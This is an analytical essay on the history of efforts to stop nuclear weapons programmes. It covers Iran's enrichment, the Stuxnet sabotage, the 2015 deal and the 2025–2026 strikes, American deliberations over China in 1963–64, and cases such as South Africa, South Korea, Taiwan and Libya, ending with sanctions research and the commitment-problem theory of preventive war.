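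In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran, which had been enriching some uranium to 20 per cent, must not accumulate enough of it for a bomb. Iran converted part of its 20 per cent gas into a solid form for reactor fuel, which kept the remaining gas below this limit. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent, and it passed the equivalent of Netanyahu's limit without an Israeli attack on the scale he had threatened.

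### Talks, sanctions and sabotage

Britain, France and Germany were the first to get results, in October 2003, when Iran promised to suspend enrichment, cooperate with the IAEA and accept the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol. In return they acknowledged its right to a civilian programme. Iran observed the protocol for about two years but never ratified it, and it resumed enrichment in January 2006.

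The IAEA's board then reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) recounts. The council demanded that Iran stop enriching and imposed sanctions when it refused. The sanctions made it harder for Iran to buy equipment, but it got round some of them by buying through companies with no open link to the nuclear programme. By 2013 Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges. Its low-enriched uranium could have yielded about six bombs after further enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*.

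Meanwhile, the United States and Israel had turned to sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm the two countries reportedly created together, damaged centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the worm probably came in on infected equipment such as a memory stick. It searched for the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed, raised the speed from about 1,064 turns a second to 1,410, and weeks later cut it almost to a standstill, while hiding the changes from the operators. The stress could wreck the thin spinning tubes, and Iranian engineers could easily have blamed the damage on poor manufacture.

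Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. A security firm discovered the worm, Stuxnet, in June 2010. Estimates of the delay it caused range from a few months to two years, but Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Stuxnet set back the plant without starting a war. Neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran also killed four scientists, at least some of whom worked on the nuclear programme. Fakhrizadeh died in November 2020 in an attack that Iranian officials said involved a remotely operated machine gun. Iran accuses Israel of these killings, which Israel did not claim at the time. The killings removed experienced people, but Iran had a large workforce and centrifuges already running.

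The United States and the European Union put much heavier sanctions on Iran's oil and banks in 2012, and its oil exports fell by roughly half. The next year Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted. The United States dropped its demand that Iran give up all enrichment. In November 2013 the two sides reached an interim agreement, under which Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent and diluted or converted its existing stock.

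### The 2015 deal and its collapse

In July 2015 Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for broad relief from American, European and UN sanctions (Kerr and Katzman, *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, 2018). Iran also disabled the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and agreed to send the used fuel from all its reactors abroad.

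The negotiators based the enrichment limits on "breakout", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* puts the estimate before the deal at two to three months. The deal lengthened this to at least a year. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the issue at the White House, later said the year was meant to give other countries time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

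American officials thought Iran was more likely to make material for a bomb at a secret plant than at an inspected one, so the deal also gave the IAEA access to uranium production and centrifuge workshops. Opponents of the deal objected that its main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. The first limits on enrichment capacity were due to loosen in January 2026.

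President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the nuclear limits for another year, then began exceeding them in stages in July 2019. Iranian officials cited a clause that let Iran stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany rejected this argument, but the US government acknowledged that the deal allowed this response. In February 2021 Iran stopped meeting its commitments altogether, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA remove the extra cameras. The agency could no longer account for how many centrifuges Iran had made.

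Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, which it blamed on Israel. Reaching that level takes almost all the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Of every 1,000 atoms in the original material, only about four still have to be removed. Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons producing such material, and had little civilian use for it.

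The table compares the deal's limits with Iran's position just before the war of June 2025, using figures from the Arms Control Association, the Congressional Research Service and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| | Limit under the 2015 deal | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67 per cent, for 15 years | 60 per cent |
| Enriched uranium | About 200 kg (300 kg as gas), for 15 years | About 9,250 kg |
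| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, for 10 years | 82 cascades at the main Natanz plant alone, 46 of them newer types |
| Breakout time | At least a year | Probably less than a week |
| Inspections | Ordinary safeguards, the Additional Protocol and checks on centrifuge production | Ordinary safeguards only |

Iran kept to the deal's limits while it was getting the benefits. The deal is the clearest case in Iran's history of an intervention that lengthened the warning time, but the United States withdrew from it before any of the enrichment limits expired. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what its power station needed, though the withdrawal did not force it to do so.

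### Why Israel held back around 2012

Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, came close to ordering an attack at least three times. In 2010 they told the armed forces to be ready to strike within hours. The military chief, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of the Mossad intelligence service, Meir Dagan, objected, according to The Conversation's *How Israel's military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran*. Ashkenazi warned of war and called an attack "a strategic mistake".

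The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) describes recorded interviews in which Barak gave his own version. In 2010, he recalled, the army said it could not yet carry out the operation. By 2011 a new military chief, Benny Gantz, said it could, but two ministers whom Barak had expected to support an attack thought Israel's losses could be too high. In 2012 the planned date coincided with a joint exercise with American forces, and Israel did not want to implicate the United States.

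President Barack Obama's administration opposed an Israeli strike. American officials feared that it would start a regional war and harm American interests, according to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of the dispute. Obama offered tighter sanctions and covert cyber operations as an alternative. The United States also monitored Israeli military activity for signs of a surprise attack, as Kahana (2019) reports in *Netanyahu to NYT*.

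Israel also worried about time. Iran was moving centrifuges into its mountain plant at Fordow, where Israeli bombs might not reach them. Israeli leaders argued that they had to act before the programme could survive an attack. The United States had more time because it had larger bombs, including a 30,000-pound one designed for buried targets. Israel could wait if it trusted the Americans to use that bomb, but otherwise it had a reason to act early.

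Some observers thought Netanyahu was bluffing to get tougher sanctions. He denied this in 2019, saying, "If I'd had a majority, I would have done it, unequivocally." Barak also said the cabinet was divided, but both men had an interest in looking resolute. Whatever Netanyahu intended, the threat gave other governments a reason to prefer sanctions to a war.

### What had changed by June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The most important differences from 2012 were these:

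| | Around 2012 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | Two to three months, by an estimate from before the 2015 deal | Probably less than a week |
| American view of Iran's intentions | No decision to build a weapon | No decision to build a weapon |
| Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon | Intact, with a large rocket arsenal | Badly weakened by war with Israel |
| Iran's air defences | Untested by Israeli attack | Damaged by Israeli strikes in 2024 |
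| American president | Obama opposed a strike | Trump did not prevent one, and later joined in |
| IAEA board | Urged Iran to cooperate | Declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement |

The first argument that there was new information is that Iran had begun enriching uranium faster. In December 2024 it changed how it fed its centrifuges at Fordow, and monthly production there of uranium enriched to 60 per cent rose to more than 34 kilograms. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms could be enough for a bomb once enriched further, so Fordow was producing enough for one bomb roughly every five weeks. By mid-May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kilograms, enough for nearly ten bombs.

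There were also signs of work on the weapon itself. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, an American research group, writes in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (2025) that Iran was resuming weapons-related research. In early 2024 US intelligence agencies still reported that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. They dropped this statement from later assessments, which suggests they had become less sure. Israel also claimed to have new evidence that Iran was working on a bomb.

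But in 2025 the agencies publicly assessed that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not restarted the programme he stopped in 2003. Trump dismissed this judgement. The short breakout time was not new either. In March 2022 an American official had put it at as little as one week, so Israel had lived with that danger for more than three years.

The IAEA's findings did not settle the matter. Its May report brought together evidence about old sites, and the board's resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned Iran's failure to explain them. The board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated fully since 2019. It also said the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The board supported a diplomatic solution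 and put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council.

The resolution passed with 19 votes on the 35-member board, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 countries abstained. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for Fordow, DW reported. Israel bombed Iran the next day, too soon for the vote to have prompted an operation on that scale, though the finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public. A similar finding by the board in 2005 had led to Iran's referral to the Security Council and to sanctions.

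The evidence that an attack had become easier and less risky fits the dates better. Hezbollah's rockets had been one of Israel's main reasons to fear a war with Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) describes the group's "major losses" in fighting that ended with a ceasefire in November 2024. Iran fired missiles at Israel twice that year and did limited damage. In October Israeli aircraft hit Iranian air defences and missile factories. In December rebels overthrew Syria's government, another Iranian ally, which made it easier for Israeli aircraft to cross the country.

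Eisenstadt reported before the war, in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, that many Israeli officials saw this weakness as a unique opportunity. American opposition had also softened. The Times of Israel reported that as early as 2019, Israeli officials considering a strike were more confident that Trump would not stand in their way than they had been about Bush or Obama. Trump preferred a deal in 2025 and opened talks in April, but the roughly two months he had given Iran to agree had just run out.

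Netanyahu later said that he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, soon after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader. That was before the production increase at Fordow and seven months before the IAEA's vote. He said he had expected Iran to hurry towards a bomb once its allies were broken. If he was right, the blows to Iran's allies had made an attack both easier and more urgent.

The lower risk of attacking better explains why Israel acted in 2025 and not in 2022 or 2023. Iran's growing uranium stock and suspected weapons research help explain why Israel acted at all. Outsiders cannot tell how much that research added without seeing Israel's evidence, but nothing published by June 2025 showed that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

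### The American strikes and the war of 2026

Israel could damage much of the programme alone, but Fordow remained the hardest target. By 22 June Israeli aircraft had suppressed many of the defences along the route, and American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz. A submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar in response, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. The regional war that American officials had feared in 2012 did not follow. Many Israelis who disliked Netanyahu praised the decision to attack, and his party gained in a wartime poll, according to NPR's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025).

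Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions in September 2025. By early 2026 Trump was negotiating with Iran again while sending more forces to the region. Netanyahu visited the White House on 11 February to keep Trump "on the path to war", according to *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The US and Israeli governments had been secretly discussing an offensive for weeks.

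The third round of talks took place in Geneva on 26 February. Iran offered to pause enrichment and later resume it only to fuel reactors, to accept monitoring, and to keep no stock of enriched uranium gas, according to an official quoted by Davenport (2026) in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, thought a deal was within reach. American officials said they had offered Iran free nuclear fuel forever and took its refusal as proof that it was not serious. Netanyahu wanted Iran to give up enrichment completely and limit its missiles.

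The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Khamenei on the first day. Trump's stated aims included preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon and destroying Iran's missiles and missile industry. He also urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The White House (2026) told Congress in a letter that Iran "continues to seek the means to possess and employ nuclear weapons" despite the 2025 strikes. Israel's military said Iran was still trying to fortify and hide its nuclear work, according to JINSA's *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026), a bulletin from an American group that supports close military ties with Israel.

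The targets reflected these wider aims. In June 2025 American forces had struck a few nuclear sites, but this time the two countries also attacked Iran's leaders, military bases and missile factories, as CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* explains. Iran hit back across the Gulf and attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Oil rose from about $72 a barrel the day before the war to $118 at the end of March.

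### How close was Iran to a weapon?

People often disagree about how close Iran was to a bomb because they are measuring different things. In May 2025 Iran could probably have enriched enough uranium for one bomb in less than a week. It would still have needed to convert the uranium from gas to metal, shape the metal and build a device around it. American officials estimated in 2015 and again in April 2022 that this work would take about a year. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, told Congress it would take "several months", without explaining his assumptions. IAEA reports indicate that Iran did not yet have a workable weapon design or a suitable system for setting off the explosives.

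By February 2026 the first of these tasks had become much harder. The bombing had cut Iran off from its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and Trump presented no evidence that Iran was rebuilding its enrichment plants. Satellite images showed some clearing up at the bombed sites and continued activity at others. On 2 March the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said the agency saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that month that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

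The case for the 2026 war therefore depended more on what Iran might do later. American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had been "intending to try to recover" from the damage to its nuclear plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). Without inspectors, nobody could rule out secret work. But on the public evidence, Iran was further from a bomb than it had been before the strikes of June 2025. Iran's weakness, the apparent success of the 2025 strikes and the wish to destroy its missiles or its government explain the war's timing better than new information about its nuclear progress does.

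The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum on 17 June, in which Iran repeated its pledge not to build nuclear weapons. They had been discussing enrichment and the existing uranium before the war, and they left both for a final deal within 60 days. Iran resumed attacks on ships, the United States resumed bombing, and on 8 July Trump declared the memorandum "over".

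## How often detected programmes were attacked or given up

The programmes in Pakistan, North Korea and Iran are well known partly because they lasted so long. Others ended sooner. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States quietly made South Korea and Taiwan give up work on nuclear weapons. Including these cases gives a better idea of how often governments stop a buildup they have detected.

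### Who attacks, and whom

After the Syrian raid, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting every case since 1941 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear facilities, or had seriously considered doing so and decided against it. They define an attack as a state's use of force, in wartime or peacetime, against facilities linked to a nuclear weapons programme, with the aim of delaying the bomb.

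Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used the cases up to 2000 to test what makes a state more likely to attack or consider attacking. They found three factors:

- the two states have a history of violent conflict;
- the target has a highly autocratic government;
- the two governments have divergent foreign policy interests.

Past violence matters because a government can imagine its old enemy using a nuclear bomb to settle the dispute. Israel had fought Iraq before it bombed the Iraqi reactor. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war with each other. Autocrats cause alarm because parliaments and courts do little to restrain them. In Fuhrmann's survey, every attacked state that lacked nuclear weapons was non-democratic.

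In 2020 other researchers reran the study's code on its data and got the same result for past violence, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online record of replications. The effect was nearly three times its standard error. The rerun confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that the study chose the right cases.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons, but they hit the programmes of only four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Most took place during wars. British commandos and Allied aircraft attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps found only two peacetime strikes up to 2012, both by Israel.

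Studies that define an attack differently reach different totals. Bélanger (2018), in *The Reputation for Restraint*, counts two American attacks in peacetime, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the invasion in 2003. Horschig, in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, includes sabotage, assassinations and cyberattacks, some of them against countries that already had the bomb, and counts 70 operations between 1940 and 2023. Force can also take the form of an ordinary war or border clash. Sobek, Foster and Robison found a link between unfinished weapons programmes and the outbreak of armed conflict in general.

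The table shows six countries that other governments considered attacking, but did not attack, before they had a nuclear arsenal.

| Possible target | Government that considered an attack | When |
|---|---|---|
| China | United States | 1963–1964 |
| Israel | Egypt | 1967 |
| South Africa | Soviet Union | 1970s |
| Pakistan | India | 1980s |
| India | Pakistan | 1984 |
| North Korea | South Korea, then the United States | 1991 and 1994 |

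All six went on to build nuclear weapons, and none of the four attacked countries has done so. This does not prove that the attacks worked, because Germany and Iraq also lost wars, and governments may have left the other six alone because they were harder to attack.

The factors better explain which states will consider an attack than which will carry one out. India had fought Pakistan, and the United States had fought North Korea, but neither attacked its opponent's nuclear programme. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with it. The attack came in 2025, after Israel and Iran had bombed each other's territory in 2024.

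### The United States and China, 1963–1964

The United States had strong reasons to want to attack China's nuclear programme. American and Chinese troops had fought in Korea, the two countries had faced each other in two crises over Taiwan, and Mao Zedong was a dictator. One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test could be the "worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct how Kennedy's government responded.

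Some early proposals involved no force. In September 1961 George McGhee, a State Department planner, suggested encouraging and perhaps helping India to "beat Communist China to the punch" by exploding a bomb first. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, refused to help spread nuclear weapons, but he approved a propaganda campaign suggesting that the Chinese were behind schedule, in the hope that people would respond to their test by asking why it had taken so long.

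In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that the president would find a nuclear China "intolerable". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to pressure China, including a blockade, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan, conventional air strikes and a nuclear strike on a single target. In his covering note, however, General Curtis LeMay called open military force "unrealistic", because China might retaliate and might not keep to a test ban it had signed under threat. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China gave in quickly or the conflict grew.

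Kennedy's advisers therefore approached the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China and stopped giving it nuclear aid. In May Bundy proposed a private discussion to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, but Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan to give West Germany and other allies a share in a NATO nuclear force. A Pentagon official then drafted a paper that ended by discussing joint American and Soviet air strikes, and Kennedy raised the idea of giving up the NATO force in return for Soviet help. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, mentioned an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

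In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban treaty, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because whoever lacked them "shouted the loudest".

Taiwan was more willing. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son, visited Washington and offered to send commandos if the United States supplied transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach the nuclear site at Baotou by air without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two governments agreed to set up a group to study raids. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan needed a great many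 flights, which is probably why the Chiefs also proposed looking into a nuclear attack.

American analysts thought the target, Baotou, had a reactor making plutonium for the first bomb, but it was a plant for processing uranium. The bomb's material came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they believed was far from finished. A successful commando raid on Baotou might have done little to delay the first test.

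Robert Johnson, another State Department planner, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. He thought China's leaders would probably stay cautious, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. Bélanger argues that American opponents of a strike typically reason this way, pointing to the target's record of restraint.

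In April 1964 Johnson finished a study of four possible attacks: American bombing, Taiwanese bombing, sabotage by agents already in China, and an air drop of Taiwanese saboteurs. A successful attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the United States might not know where all the plants were. An attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it could rebuild underground, and in the meantime it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson did not think the threat justified these military risks or the political damage from an unprovoked attack.

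Bundy still favoured doing more. He wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, though Burr and Richelson think he may have meant only that he wanted more analysis.

On 15 September 1964 the advisers of Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, recommended letting China's test go ahead rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider bombing the plants if war broke out for another reason, or if the Soviet Union was willing to join in. Johnson approved this the same day. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

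Johnson was then running for re-election as the candidate of peace and trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the question. American officials had detected the buildup years before the test, debated it at the highest level, and decided they could tolerate the result.

### The Soviet Union and South Africa

About twelve years after refusing to join an attack on China, the Soviet Union reportedly proposed one on South Africa, which was building a uranium enrichment plant, known as the Y Plant, near Pretoria. According to Fuhrmann, Soviet leaders considered a strike when they detected apparent preparations for a nuclear test, and they asked the United States to help attack the plant, but the Americans did not agree.

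The story depends heavily on Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union. He dated the proposal to 1976, a year before the test preparations became known, so it is uncertain when the proposal was made and how serious it was.

The evidence is better for August 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet government told the United States, which confirmed the finding with its own satellite. Both countries, along with Britain, France and West Germany, put pressure on South Africa, which denied planning a test and abandoned the site.

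This stopped the test but not the programme. The Y Plant began producing highly enriched uranium in 1978, and South Africa later built six bombs. It began giving them up in 1989, as the Cold War was ending and its government was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule.

### Did fear of retaliation prevent attacks?

The 2010 study found very little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks on nuclear programmes. Records of individual decisions give the opposite impression. LeMay and Robert Johnson worried about what China would do, and in 1994 American officials feared retaliation against Seoul. Indian officials who considered bombing Pakistan's plant at Kahuta thought that "the international community would condemn us". When Israel asked President George W. Bush to destroy the Syrian reactor in 2007, he declined because he expected "severe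 blowback". Fuhrmann cites several of these cases as evidence that such consequences can deter an attack, but concedes in a note that many of these factors were statistically insignificant.

A well-armed country tends to give its neighbours both more reason to attack its nuclear plants and more reason to fear doing so. This may partly explain why the data show no link between a country's strength and its chance of being attacked. If the two effects roughly cancel out, no link will appear even if fear affected every decision. A general measure of military strength would also leave out local facts such as the distance from North Korea's guns to Seoul.

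A study's results also depend on whether it counts only actual attacks or includes attacks that a government only considered. Suppose ten governments each face a threatening programme, and five of the ten targets can retaliate heavily. All ten governments ask for attack plans. Four of the five whose targets can't retaliate heavily go ahead, but only one of the other five does. Including the considered attacks would hide this difference, because all ten governments would be counted.

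| | Considered or carried out an attack | Carried out an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak targets | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Strong targets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Retaliation matters a great deal in this example, but its effect disappears when attacked and abandoned programmes are counted together. Even if only attacks are counted, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the gap would not be statistically significant on a standard test. The real number of attacks is small enough for the same problem to arise.

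The data also depend on what governments write down and later release. The first public documentation of Kennedy's interest in attacking China appeared in 1988. The same year, Bundy dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but files declassified later showed he was wrong. If fear stops a government before anyone asks for a plan, the case looks the same in the data as one in which the government never wanted to attack.

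Some cases are included on the basis of disputed evidence. Fuhrmann accepts an account in which Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Kahuta and called it off at the last minute, but American analysts at the time thought she had not decided.

The fear of retaliation in the records is too frequent and too specific to be only an excuse, though officials may also exaggerate the danger when they have less respectable reasons to hold back, such as an election. This fear probably does little to stop a threatened government from planning an attack, but makes it much less likely to carry one out.

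### Giving up without a strike

The United States protected South Korea, so it could credibly threaten to abandon it, which it could not do with China or North Korea. President Park Chung Hee began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 troops from the country. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a reactor from Canada.

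India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 led American officials to examine such purchases more closely, and by the end of the year they had concluded that South Korea was working towards a bomb. They pressed France and Canada to help stop the programme. They also warned Park that he could lose American loans for a nuclear power station and that the whole relationship, including military protection, was at risk. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant in January 1976. Some weapons-related research probably continued until after Park's assassination in 1979.

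The United States had to stop Taiwan twice. Taiwan began its own programme in response to the Chinese nuclear test that Chiang Ching-kuo had wanted to prevent. It bought a Canadian research reactor of the type that made plutonium for India's explosion and began work on reprocessing. After American officials threatened to end nuclear cooperation in 1976 and 1977, Taiwan promised not to reprocess fuel and dismantled its laboratory.

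Taiwan's engineers secretly resumed work on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. But Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA. In January 1988 the agency helped him escape to the United States, and the American government then made Taiwan shut the programme's reactor permanently. Without such a senior informant, the American government might have found out much later.

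Libya was an enemy of the United States and had no American protection to lose. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, bought centrifuges and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan, who had begun selling Pakistan's technology abroad. In March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached Britain about giving up their weapons programmes. In October American and allied officials diverted a Libya-bound ship to Italy and found thousands of centrifuge parts on board. Gaddafi renounced the programme on 19 December, and American aircraft flew much of the equipment out a few weeks later.

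Bush presented this as a benefit of invading Iraq. Others give more credit to years of sanctions and to talks that began in the 1990s about Libya's part in bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The timing supports both explanations. Libya was also giving up less than it seemed, because it had never got an enrichment plant working and much of the equipment was still in crates.

### Sanctions work best before a programme starts

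In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) and his book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions seem to fail so often because they work mainly on states that depend on the United States for trade, aid or protection, and often before a programme begins. American laws of the late 1970s, including the Symington and Glenn amendments, made the threat of sanctions believable, so a leader whose country had much to lose could foresee the penalty and decide not to start a programme.

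In terms of Iklé's argument about deterrence, dependence increases what a violator stands to lose, and the laws make a response more likely. The states that start a programme anyway are mostly those with little to lose, so the United States usually imposes sanctions on governments that can withstand them. Anyone who looks only at those cases will underestimate how well the threat of sanctions works.

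Horschig likewise writes that sanctions have deterred states from starting programmes but have not stopped active ones. Pakistan's programme began in 1972, before the new laws, and survived the aid cutoffs of 1979 and 1990. South Korea and Taiwan had also started programmes by then, but they depended so heavily on the United States that threats were enough to stop them. Iran depended very little on the United States, but heavier sanctions and the promise of relief helped bring about the 2015 limits on enrichment.

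Miller's argument is hard to prove for any one country, because a government that never started a programme may have feared sanctions or may not have wanted the bomb. His best evidence is that most of the states that have pursued nuclear weapons since the late 1970s had few ties to the United States, including Libya, Syria and North Korea.

### A rough count

Programmes that end early leave little record, whereas North Korea's has produced decades of estimates, negotiations and news. Jo and Gartzke, whose list of nuclear weapons programmes other researchers have used, leave out Egypt because it never acquired the large reactors it would have needed to make plutonium. If that was because foreign suppliers refused to sell them, the list shows a successful effort to stop a programme as a country that never had one.

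Old forecasts give some idea of what is missing. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that eight more states might have nuclear weapons within ten years. According to Carl Robichaud in Asterisk, they were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by 1973. India and South Africa built them later, and the other four never did.

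Robichaud thinks most countries that could have built a bomb weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. Outside pressure was only part of the reason, as alliances also gave them another way to feel safe. It would be wrong to count Sweden or Japan as cases where foreigners stopped a buildup.

Twelve well-known programmes since 1960 divide like this:

| Result | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
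| Built nuclear weapons before anyone attacked the programme | China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea | 6 |
| Came under attack and have not built nuclear weapons | Iraq, Syria, Iran | 3 |
| Gave up under pressure or in a deal, without a strike | South Korea, Taiwan, Libya | 3 |

On this count, other governments failed to prevent the bomb in half the cases. The proportion depends on which states are counted. Adding Sweden, Argentina and Brazil, which dropped their nuclear weapons options largely for their own reasons, lowers it to six in 15, or 40 per cent. Ten of the 25 states that Montgomery and Mount treated as having tried for a bomb have built one, also 40 per cent, but their list includes the United States and other early nuclear powers that nobody was in a position to stop.

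Programmes in the same category also differed. American officials knew about India's reactor, but India's 1974 nuclear explosion surprised them. Iraq expanded its weapons effort after the 1981 strike and gave it up only after losing a war. Nobody knows how Iran's programme will end. Pakistan and North Korea are therefore fairly typical of states that were determined and hard to punish, but not of all the states that showed interest in nuclear weapons.

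Israel took part in the attacks on all three countries in the middle row. Outside a war already under way, only Israel and the United States have bombed a nuclear programme to keep a country from getting its first weapon. The United States attacked Iran nine days after Israel did.

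## Why governments that see a threat may still wait

American officials studied how to destroy China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964, and had a plan to bomb North Korea's in 1994. Both times they held back, though they thought the United States would be worse off if its rival got the bomb. Political scientists who study preventive war try to explain when a government in that position will fight. Much depends on how far the bomb would shift the balance of power, how damaging a war would be, and how soon the programme is likely to succeed.

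### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose a strong state and a weak state are dividing something worth 100 a year. The strong state would have a 90% chance of winning a war, and the winner would take everything. The strong state would also lose 5 a year from fighting, and the weak state would lose 1. War would therefore give the strong state an average of 85 a year and the weak state 9, so both would prefer any split that gives the strong state between 85 and 91.

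Now suppose the weak state is building a nuclear weapon that would cut the strong state's chance of winning to 55 per cent. With the bomb, the weak state could expect 44 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave the strong state at most 56. The weak state might promise today to keep accepting 10, but the strong state knows that its rival could safely demand more once it had the bomb. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. The strong state has to choose between fighting while it is likely to win and accepting the shift in power.

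A strong state is sometimes better off not fighting. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2011) found that when one side already has a new weapon, war is more likely if the other side's acquiring it would probably cause a large and lasting shift in power. In the numbers above, the bomb would move 35 a year from the strong state to the weak one, and a war would cost the two states a combined 6 a year. If the war cost them more than 35 a year, the strong state would be better off living with the bomb.

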